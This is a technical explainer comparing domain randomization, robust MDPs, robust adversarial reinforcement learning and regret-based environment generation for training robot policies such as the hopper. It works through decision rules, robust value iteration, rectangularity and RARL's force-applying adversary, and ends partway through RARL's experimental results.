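# Regret-based environment generation compared with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, robust MDPs and active domain randomization

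## Training one policy for many possible environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Robots do most of this learning in a physics simulator, because trials on real machines are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A simulator needs a value for every physical quantity, such as the weight of the robot's body or the grip of the floor, and some of those values will be wrong for the place where the learned behaviour, called the policy, later has to work. Several lines of research try to train policies that cope with such differences without further training. They differ in which simulated environments they train on and in how they judge whether a policy copes.

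The hopper, a two-dimensional one-legged robot with three joints, is a common test case. It earns reward for moving forward and for every time step that it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate hopper policies at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 and tested each at other masses. None of the policies worked across the whole range. Even when the mass differed only slightly from the training value, the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward.

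A wider experiment varied torso mass (from 3 to 9), ground friction (from 1.5 to 2.5), joint damping and joint inertia. It compared training only at the average values, training on environments drawn at random from the whole range, and training on random environments but learning only from the worst tenth of runs during the second half of training. The table gives the total reward per episode over a grid of test environments. A total above roughly 2,500 means the hopper keeps moving for the whole episode without falling.

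| Training environments | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average values only | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 |
| Random draws, all runs | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 |
| Random draws, worst tenth of runs | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 |

Training at the average values did worst in every column. Choosing between the two kinds of random drawing is harder, because learning from the worst runs lowers the mean by about 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much weight the bad environments deserve, which more simulation does not settle.

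### Environments, return and regret

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $P$ that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the hopper, a state consists of positions and velocities, and an action consists of joint torques. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

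The environment parameters $\theta$ are the settings that a designer leaves open: a mass, a friction coefficient, the position of a wall, a force that pushes on the robot. One value of $\theta$ gives one environment, with its own transition model $P_\theta$. The return of a policy in that environment is the discounted sum of rewards that it can expect to collect in an episode:

$$U_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

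(The hopper figures above leave out discounting.) Some environment parameters, such as a mass, stay fixed for a whole episode, while others, such as a push, can change during it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases by letting $\theta$ be a sequence with one entry per time step.

The uncertainty set $\Theta$ contains the values of $\theta$ for which the policy should still perform well, such as every combination of a torso mass from 3 to 9 and a friction from 1.5 to 2.5. Some authors define the set directly on transition models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the example of all transition probabilities within a margin $\epsilon$ of the frequencies in a data set.

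A task is partially observable when the policy receives only part of the state, such as the few squares of a maze in front of the agent. Unknown parameters have much the same effect. The hopper policies in *EPOpt* had no access to the torso mass, so two environments could look identical at the first step and then respond differently to the same torque. A policy with memory can infer something about $\theta$ from the effects of its earlier actions. In their theoretical analysis, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen and Hu (2021) identify memory as important for this kind of training.

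Regret compares a policy with the best that any policy could do in the same environment:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)$$

Suppose a policy gets a return of 1,900 with a heavy torso, where the maximum possible is 2,000, and 2,800 with a light one, where the maximum is 3,500. Its regret is 100 with the heavy torso and 700 with the light one, even though its return is higher with the light one.

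### Adversaries and equilibrium

Many robust training methods set up a game between a protagonist, the agent whose policy matters, and an adversary that chooses the environment. The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Grand-Clément gives a small example that reduces to such a game. From a starting state, the protagonist can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$. The adversary decides which action leads to a good state worth 1 and which leads to a bad state worth 0. The protagonist receives the value of the state it reaches, and the adversary receives the negative of that value.

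| | Adversary makes $a_1$ good | Adversary makes $a_2$ good |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist takes $a_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Protagonist takes $a_2$ | 0 | 1 |

If the protagonist always takes $a_1$, the adversary makes $a_2$ good and the payoff is 0. If the protagonist takes $a_1$ with probability $x$, the expected payoff is $x$ in the left column and $1-x$ in the right one. The worst case is the smaller of these two numbers, and it is highest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. If the adversary picks each column half the time, the protagonist's expected payoff is 1/2 whatever it does. When both players mix evenly, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

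At the equilibrium, it no longer matters who commits first, because the highest payoff the protagonist can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the adversary can limit it to. Without randomization, these payoffs would be 0 and 1, respectively.

### Three rules for choosing a policy

Nobody knows the probability of each $\theta$ in advance, so there is no obvious distribution to train on. Decision theorists have long studied how to choose without probabilities. Dennis and colleagues connect three of the decision theorists' rules to three ways of generating training environments.

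Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all the possibilities as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{\text{average}} \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{Uniform}(\Theta)}\big[U_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

This corresponds to domain randomization, which samples $\theta$ from a fixed distribution and ignores how the policy is doing.

Abraham Wald's rule uses no probabilities at all. It ranks each policy by its return in the environment that is worst for it, and takes the policy for which that figure is highest:

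$$\pi_{\text{maximin}} \in \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} U_\theta(\pi)$$

An adversary rewarded with the negative of the protagonist's return pushes training towards this maximin return. Learning from the worst tenth of runs, as in the hopper table, is a less strict version of the same objective.

Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to apply the worst case to regret instead:

$$\pi_{\text{regret}} \in \arg\min_\pi \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

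Rewarding a generator for high regret is meant to produce this minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED algorithm rewards its generator this way and uses a second agent to estimate the best achievable return.

Wald's and Savage's rules coincide when the best achievable return is the same number $c$ in every environment, as in the two-by-two game above. Regret is then $c - U_\theta(\pi)$, so the environment with the lowest return also has the highest regret. Outside such special cases the two rules differ, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse them.

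Each rule has a known weakness, and statisticians still disagree about which to use. Averaging can favour a policy that does well in most environments but fails badly in a few. Maximin can discard information. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that when maximin is used to choose a medical treatment after a randomized trial, the choice does not depend on the trial data, and that Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic".

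The usual objection to minimax regret is that it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains. Adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule selects, because it can change the best achievable payoff in some state. *Econometrics For Decision Making* concludes that this is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. The objection still has a practical consequence for trained policies, because the options are the policies that the maximum in the regret formula ranges over. A larger neural network can represent more policies, so using one could in principle change which policy the rule selects.

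Dennis and colleagues also prove a more general result relating decision rules to training distributions. They define unsupervised environment design (UED) as the automatic choice of a distribution over $\theta$ in response to the current policy, and write that choice as a function $\Lambda(\pi)$. For Laplace's rule, $\Lambda(\pi)$ is the uniform distribution for every $\pi$. For Wald's, it puts all the probability on the environment where $\pi$ earns least. For Savage's, it is a mixture of a point mass on the environment with the highest regret and a baseline distribution.

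The theorem covers rankings of deterministic policies in finite problems. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return is higher than the other's best. Any ranking that respects total domination, and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal, is the ranking by expected return under some way $\Lambda$ of picking environments. The theorem does not guarantee that a learner trained in those environments will reach the top-ranked policy.

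### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is the simplest of these methods and the usual baseline for the others. The designer picks a range and a distribution for each parameter. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value of $\theta$. The policy acts in the resulting environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with no other changes, updates the policy on the data collected.

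It remains current practice. In *GOTT* (2026), a system for manipulating objects with robot hands, the simulator redraws all physics parameters at every reset. It multiplies each object's nominal mass by a factor between 0.5 and 3 and actuator stiffness by a factor between 0.5 and 2, draws the object's friction between 0.5 and 1.5, and adds pushes of up to 2 newtons. All the distributions are uniform.

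A uniform distribution over a parameter's range depends on the scale on which it is uniform. If a robot's joint stiffness is multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, it falls below its nominal value one time in three. If the factor is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, it does so half the time. Both distributions express ignorance about the same range, but they train the policy on different mixtures of robots, and the principle of insufficient reason gives no way to choose between them. *TRANSIC* (2024), another robot-manipulation system, uses uniform scaling for masses and friction and log-uniform scaling for joint stiffness and damping.

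The designer also has to decide which parameters to vary. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) recommends first identifying the ones that matter, because the computation needed to estimate an average over environments grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The mass of an idealized rolling ball, for example, does not matter. The review adds that most approaches cannot guarantee that the sampled combinations of parameter values are physically plausible.

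A policy can sometimes handle variation in a parameter that was fixed during training. Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6, varied only friction, damping and inertia, and trained on the worst tenth of runs. The policy still handled a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied mass.

Although domain randomization optimizes an average, regret is also a natural way to evaluate it. Chen and Hu bound the difference between the return of the policy it produces and that of an optimal policy in the real environment, which is the policy's regret at the true $\theta$. They prove that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without any real-world training data.

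### "Minimax" and "regret" in the literature

In these fields, "minimax" often means maximin return. The usage comes from problems stated in losses, where minimizing the greatest loss is the same as maximizing the least gain. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) calls its objective "minimax", although the protagonist maximizes its return against an adversary that lowers it. Dennis and colleagues include a table that gives maximin as the decision rule for a "minimax adversary". *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) uses "minimax" for the rule that maximizes worst-case utility and treats minimax regret as a separate rule. The terms "maximin return" and "minimax regret" distinguish the two objectives.

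"Regret" has a second meaning in the theory of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. There it means the total reward lost over all rounds of learning, compared with always choosing the best option. In Savage's rule, regret compares one policy with the best policy in a single environment, without adding up losses over rounds of learning. Dennis and colleagues trace the bandit literature back to Savage's proposal, which explains the shared name.

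### What separates the methods

Robust MDPs, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, active domain randomization and regret-based generation all let the choice of environment depend on the policy, unlike domain randomization. They differ in what the adversary controls, what it is rewarded for, and what has been proved about the resulting policy. The adversary may control transition probabilities, forces on the robot's body, simulator settings, or the layout of a maze.

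When the adversary is itself a learner, proofs often apply to the protagonist's policy at a Nash equilibrium. Such a guarantee holds only if training reaches that equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues concede that multi-agent learning may not always converge.

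## Robust Markov decision processes: planning against the worst model in a set

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) applies Wald's rule to an MDP with uncertain transition probabilities. The planner knows the states, the actions and the rewards, but it knows only that the transition model $P$ lies somewhere in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; U_P(\pi)$$

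Here $U_P(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $P$. In the basic version, the planner computes the policy from the set of models without running any episodes.

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most early versions described the uncertainty by linear constraints on the transition probabilities, which made them slow to solve and often led to very cautious policies. Two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, independently gave the model its modern form. They used statistical distances to define the set of possible models and extended value iteration, a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs, to the worst case. Both relied on the rectangularity assumption, which lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for different states and actions.

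Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that the problem is NP-hard without such an assumption, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. They and others also showed that a weaker form of rectangularity is enough. Grand-Clément's 2026 notes collect the current theory for problems with finitely many states and actions.

### The robust Bellman equation

Value iteration assigns each state $s$ a value $v(s)$, the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards. In an ordinary MDP, the values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over models:

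$$v(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a) \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. This version of the equation assumes that the adversary can choose from each set separately.

Robust value iteration starts from any guess for the values, such as zero everywhere, and sweeps through the states. In each state, an inner minimization finds, for every action, the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that makes the sum smallest under the current values. An outer maximization then picks the action whose smallest sum is largest, and that sum becomes the state's new value. Once the values converge, the maximizing actions form the policy.

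Suppose a state offers two actions that both end the episode. The safe action gives a reward of 6. The risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, where $p$ is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The inner minimization sets $p$ to 0.5, which gives the risky action a value of 5. The outer maximization therefore picks the safe action, and the state gets a value of 6. If another state always leads to this one with no reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the next sweep gives that earlier state a value of 5.4.

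A planner that used the midpoint of the interval, 0.7, would value the risky action at 7 and take it. Minimax regret would also select the risky action, because the highest regret is 1 for the risky action and 3 for the safe one.

The sweeps converge because the update is a contraction. If two sets of values differ by at most $d$ in every state, the terms in square brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$, and neither averaging nor taking minima and maxima can widen that gap. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less, whatever the starting guess. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$, but can take 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

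The planner cannot compute the error directly, but it can bound it using the change in values over the last sweep. If no value changed by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the error was at most $\epsilon$. Grand-Clément also shows that a policy based on these approximate values falls short of the best worst-case return by at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

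### Building the set from data

The simplest way to plan from data is to count how often each action led to each next state and treat those frequencies as the true probabilities. The planner then tends to overestimate the return of the policy it picks, because an action whose success rate came out too high by chance is more likely to look best. Ou and Bi point out that in a sequential problem this "optimizer's curse" persists over the whole planning period.

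A robust planner centres the set on the observed frequencies and adds a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. In the example above, a planner that had seen the risky action succeed in 14 of 20 trials would estimate $p$ at 0.7, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 0.9, and would choose the safe action. After 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval would run from 0.61 to 0.79, the robust value of the risky action would be 6.1, and the planner would choose the risky action.

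The set can also contain every distribution within a given distance of the observed frequencies, rather than giving an interval for each probability. Common measures of this distance are the sum of absolute differences (the 1-norm), the Euclidean distance (the 2-norm) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose the data come from a fixed true model $P^0$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the robust policy, and let $z$ be its worst-case return over the set. Then

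$$\Pr\big(U_{P^0}(\hat\pi) \ge z\big) \;\ge\; \Pr\big(P^0 \in \mathcal{P}\big)$$

If the set contains the true model, a policy's true return is at least its minimum return over the set. So if the procedure for building the set captures the true model 95% of the time, the policy's true return will be no lower than this minimum at least 95% of the time.

For this to hold, the set has to contain the correct probabilities for all states and actions at once. With 100 unknown probabilities, one simple correction raises the confidence level of each interval to 99.95% to reach 95% overall. The interval for 70 successes in 100 trials then widens to roughly 0.54 to 0.86, and the safe action again has the better worst case. Keeping the guarantee therefore requires wider intervals as the number of unknowns grows, at least with this correction.

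The guarantee also covers only errors in estimating the model that produced the data. If someone collects the data on a dry floor and then runs the robot on a wet one, the confidence level no longer applies. The worst-case return still holds if the set contains a model of the wet floor, but whether it does depends on the designer's judgement, not on the statistics.

### Two kinds of rectangularity

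In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the next-state distribution independently for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

Suppose a state offers two actions, each giving a reward of 10 with an estimated probability of 0.7, and the adversary can lower these two probabilities by 0.4 in total. An s-rectangular set can express this shared limit. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary lowers that action's probability by the full 0.4, and the expected reward falls to 3. If the agent chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin, the adversary can lower the expected reward only to 5, however it divides the 0.4 between them.

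An (s,a)-rectangular set cannot represent the shared budget. The smallest such set that contains all these models lets the adversary lower both probabilities by 0.4 at the same time. Each action is then worth 3, and tossing a coin no longer helps.

Ou and Bi describe the difference in terms of what the adversary knows. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, it can in effect see the agent's action before it picks the transition probabilities. With an s-rectangular set, it has to commit before the agent acts, so the agent can gain from being unpredictable. The Bellman equation changes accordingly, with the agent now choosing a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action:

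$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \; \min_{P(\cdot \mid s, \cdot) \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

Each update now requires solving a small zero-sum game. The update is still a contraction, so value iteration converges at the same rate per sweep, but each sweep takes more computation.

| Uncertainty set | An optimal policy | How to compute it |
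|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | Value iteration with a separate minimization for each action |
| s-rectangular and convex | Depends only on the current state, but may have to randomize | Value iteration with a small game in each state |
| General | May have to remember earlier states and actions | NP-hard |

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its models. The (s,a)-rectangular case does not need this condition. (All the results also assume that the set is closed, so that a worst model exists.)

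Grand-Clément shows that if $n$ quantities are uncertain in a state, the agent never needs to randomize over more than $n + 1$ actions there, so with one unknown per state it needs at most two. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even in small problems. In one of the notes' examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one of the actions with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73. Algorithms therefore compute a close approximation.

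In both tractable cases, the best policy and the adversary's best model form a Nash equilibrium, so it does not matter which side commits first. This links robust MDPs to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in which two players act repeatedly and jointly determine the next state. An (s,a)-rectangular problem corresponds to a game where the players take turns, and an s-rectangular problem to one where they move simultaneously.

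### Faster algorithms for s-rectangular sets

The main practical objection to s-rectangular sets used to be the computation needed to solve a game in every state on every sweep. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem solved these games with general-purpose optimization software, which mostly limited their method to small problems. Later methods were faster but had other restrictions. A 2021 method by Derman and colleagues runs almost as fast as ordinary value iteration, but its adversary can use probabilities that are negative or do not add up to 1, which can make the policy too cautious.

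*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives a common method for sets in which the actions in a state share a budget, as in the example with two risky actions. The worst-case value of such a state is the lowest level to which the adversary can push every action at once without exceeding the budget. In the example that level is 5, because lowering each action from 7 to 5 takes 0.2 from the shared budget. The method therefore must find how far one action's probabilities have to move before its value drops to a given level. This is a projection problem, a search for the nearest point that satisfies a condition, and it is much simpler than the original game.

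Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs. The algorithms handle 1-norm, 2-norm and divergence-based sets, but not s-rectangular sets whose budget cannot be written as a sum over actions, such as some ellipsoids. For the common sets, speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer the more pessimistic (s,a)-rectangular version.

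### How rectangular sets can be too pessimistic

Even an s-rectangular set leaves out any link between different states. Suppose an agent passes through two states in a row, receiving 10 with probability $p$ in the first and with probability $1-p$ in the second. The planner knows that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Without discounting, the expected total is $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$, whatever $p$ is.

A rectangular adversary chooses $p$ separately in the two states. It picks 0.3 in the first state, where a low value reduces the reward, and 0.7 in the second, where a high value does. The robust planner therefore computes a total of $3 + 3 = 6$. If the agent could take a guaranteed reward of 7 instead, the planner would take it and give up 3 in expected reward under every model that is actually possible.

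The same thing happens with physical parameters. The hopper's torso mass, for example, can be anywhere from 3 to 9. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these hoppers also contains robots whose torso is heavy in positions where weight makes them fall and light in positions where they need weight to stay stable. The planner has to prepare for these robots even though no real hopper's mass changes with its position.

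The guarantee still holds when a set is enlarged to make it rectangular. The larger set contains every model in the original one, so its worst-case return is still a lower bound on the policy's return under any original model. But the bound may be far too low, and the planner may reject good policies because of models that cannot occur.

### Why general sets are hard

Keeping the links between states avoids this problem but makes the calculation much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. The proof uses a traveller who moves between $n$ towns along one-way roads, starts in the first town and earns a reward of 1 whenever they are in it. The traveller has no decisions to make. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and those on the roads into it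 must too. This second constraint links the towns.

Under this constraint, the traveller takes at most $n$ steps on average to get back to the first town. The adversary tries to make this trip as long as possible, but because of discounting, a variable travel time gives the traveller a higher return than a fixed one with the same average. The return therefore cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it reaches that bound only if every trip takes exactly $n$ steps. That requires a route that visits every town once before going back to the start. Deciding whether a road network has such a route, called a Hamiltonian cycle, is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case return exactly is at least as hard.

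Finding the policy with the best worst-case return is NP-hard even when the set contains only two models. Maximizing the average return over two models is also NP-hard, so the difficulty does not come only from planning for the worst case. Domain randomization maximizes this average, so no known algorithm can optimize its objective efficiently in general, even with two environments.

Links between states also invalidate the premise of value iteration that each state has its own value. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent earns $1-p$ in state A. In state B it can choose between earning nothing and a gamble worth $2p-1$. The same $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, applies in both states, and the episode ends after one step.

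If the agent always starts in B, the worst case for the gamble is $p = 0$, so the agent should refuse it. If it starts in A or B with equal probability, refusing the gamble gives a worst-case return of 0, at $p = 1$. Accepting it half the time gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

for every $p$, because what the agent loses in one state it gains in the other. The best choice in B therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in A. No update that looks at B alone can find it.

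This limitation applies to nearly all linked sets. For a closed and convex set, the robust Bellman equation is correct for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. Any other tractable class must restrict something else, such as the rewards, or use a different kind of calculation.

Researchers have found several such classes. The k-rectangular sets that Mannor and colleagues introduced in 2016 allow some coupling between states. In factor models, which Goyal and Grand-Clément studied in 2023, all transition probabilities depend on a small number of underlying factors. Tirinzoni and colleagues described a class in 2018 that limits the averages of certain features over whole trajectories. These classes are useful when the uncertainty has the structure they assume. A robot's body mass, which affects all its movements, usually nonlinearly,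 does not generally fit any of them.

### Fixed and changing models

In the objective given at the start, the adversary picks one model and keeps it for the whole episode. This suits a constant property such as mass, but not the pushes applied by the learned adversaries of Pinto and colleagues, which choose a new force at every step.

When the adversary can choose again at every step, the solution depends on what it sees before each choice. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary sees the current state and the agent's action, the problem has the same value as planning against a fixed model from the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. If it sees the state but not the action, and $\mathcal{P}$ is convex, the same holds for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$.

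The fixed and the changing problem therefore have the same value whenever the set is (s,a)-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex. In such a set, the adversary's best reply to a policy that depends only on the current state also depends only on the current state, so the adversary gains nothing from being able to change the model later.

If $p$ can change between the two states, the total can fall to 6 and the rectangular calculation is exact. The calculation is too pessimistic only when $p$ has to stay the same.

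With links between states, the gap can be very large. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with no choice of action moves between two states and earns 1 each time it stays where it is. One model always sends it to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and the adversary can also mix the two. An adversary that alternates between the models makes the agent move at every step, so the return is 0. If the adversary has to keep one mixture for the whole episode, the lowest return it can force at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 4.99, out of a possible 10.

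The difference also determines whether an agent can benefit from learning during an episode. In a repeated version of the earlier two-by-two game, the adversary decides once, before the episode, which action leads to the good state, worth 1. After each visit to the good or the bad state, the agent returns to the start and chooses again.

Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin every time, which gives a return of 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With memory, it can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and from then on always take the action that leads to the good state. This gives a return of about 4.29 whichever decision the adversary made, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knew the decision from the start. The difference is small because the agent can use what it learns from the first toss for the rest of the episode.

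If the adversary can decide again before each of the agent's choices, the outcome of the first choice carries no information about the next one. The agent's best worst-case return is again 2.37, and the agent can achieve it without memory.

Even when the parameter is fixed, learning it does not always improve the worst-case return. Suppose the adversary instead chooses a fixed probability $q$ that the first action leads to the good state, and the second action leads there with probability $1-q$. If the adversary sets $q$ to 1/2, both actions are equally good. The agent can still learn $q$, but this does not help it, and the worst-case return is again 2.37. At any other value of $q$, the policy with memory does better than the coin-tossing one, but maximin ranks the two equally because they have the same worst case.

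Timing also matters for domain randomization. If the simulator drew $\theta$ independently at every step instead of once per episode, without showing it to the agent, the policy would in effect train in a single environment with the average transition probabilities. It would then have no fixed hidden parameter to identify.

### One parameter shared by every state

Most environment generators set $\theta$ once for the whole environment. For example, a friction coefficient changes the outcome of an action in every state where the robot touches the ground, and a maze wall blocks movement from several neighbouring squares. The uncertainty set is then $\{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$, which is generally not rectangular because the same $\theta$ applies in every state. An exception would be a parameter that affects only one state, such as the grip of a single loose tile.

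A planner can handle a shared $\theta$ in two ways. It can replace the set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Value iteration then works and gives a valid lower bound on the return, but the policy also has to guard against environments that no single $\theta$ can produce. Alternatively, the planner can keep $\theta$ shared. This describes the problem correctly, but planning is again NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory.

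The problem is hard because $\theta$ is hidden. If the agent could observe $\theta$ at the start of each episode, the problem would split into one ordinary MDP for each value of $\theta$, and the agent could use the best policy for each. When the agent has to infer $\theta$ from what happens, its actions both earn rewards and reveal which environment it is in. That information is useful only if $\theta$ stays fixed long enough for the agent to act on it.

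The hopper's positions and velocities are also continuous, so it has no finite list of states, and the finite-state results of Grand-Clément and of Ho and colleagues do not apply to it directly. A planner could divide the states into a grid, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of joints. Methods for such robots usually train a neural network on simulated episodes instead, without the convergence guarantee that the contraction gives to robust value iteration.

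## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: an adversary that applies forces during training

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. Like robust MDPs, RARL aims for a good worst-case return, but it replaces planning with a game in a simulator. One neural network learns to control a robot while another learns to push it off balance.

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that treats errors in a model as extra forces and designs the controller as if an opponent chose them. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles an extra force opposing the motion at the point of contact. A policy that withstands all such forces should also work on the rougher floor. Morimoto and Doya applied this approach to reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues scaled it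 up with neural networks.

Pinto and colleagues argue that domain randomization would require a list of every parameter that might be wrong, which nobody can write. RARL doesn't need this list, but the designer still has to decide where the adversary's forces act and how large they can be.

### How the two policies learn

At each time step, both players observe the state $s_t$. The protagonist chooses an action $a_t$, such as a set of joint torques, from its policy $\mu$. At the same time, the adversary chooses forces $f_t$ from its policy $\nu$. The simulator applies both and returns a reward $r_t$. The protagonist receives $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, so the game is zero-sum:

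$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the players:

1. Start both networks from random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes in which both players act, and update the protagonist. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary on the negative rewards.
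4. Go back to step 2 and continue for a set number of rounds.

While one player learns, the other is part of the learner's environment, so both can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change a policy. The adversary has to keep learning because otherwise the protagonist could overfit to one pattern of forces.

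The adversary can push in ways that the robot's own motors cannot. For the hopper, it applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that moves in a plane, it pushes the torso and both feet.

The forces the adversary learns to apply are easy to interpret. When the hopper is in the air, the adversary pushes horizontally to slow it down. When the foot is on the ground, the adversary reduces the foot's grip by counteracting gravity. In the inverted pendulum task, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, the adversary pushes an upright pole in the direction the cart is already moving, so the cart must speed up to stay under it. A push in the opposite direction would be easier to correct, since the cart would only have to slow down.

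### What the force limit controls

For any fixed adversary policy $\nu$, the protagonist faces an ordinary MDP with the transition model

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s)}\big[P(s' \mid s,a,f)\big]$$

Choosing an adversary policy therefore amounts to choosing a transition model. The uncertainty set contains the models $P_\nu$ for all adversary policies $\nu$ whose forces stay within the limit. Raising the limit adds models to the set, which can lower the worst-case return but never raise it.

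The adversary does not see the protagonist's current action, and its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. The uncertainty set is therefore s-rectangular, and it includes forces that vary between states in ways that a constant error in mass or friction could not produce.

Pinto and colleagues liken the force limit to a risk percentile. *EPOpt* trained on the worst tenth of runs, and the average return over such a share of the worst cases is called the conditional value at risk. An adversary that lowers the protagonist's return also shifts training towards bad episodes, and a stronger adversary shifts it towards a lower percentile. With a force limit of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training. The comparison is loose because a percentile requires a probability distribution over environments, which a force limit does not provide.

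If the limit on the adversary's forces is too high, training becomes unstable because the protagonist sees a very biased sample of situations. In the extreme case, the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from completing the task. Every policy then has an equally bad worst case, so the objective can't be used to choose between them.

### The original experiments

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained 50 policies with each method on every task, using a different random seed for each policy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward for the best of each set of 50 policies, tested without any disturbance.

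| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

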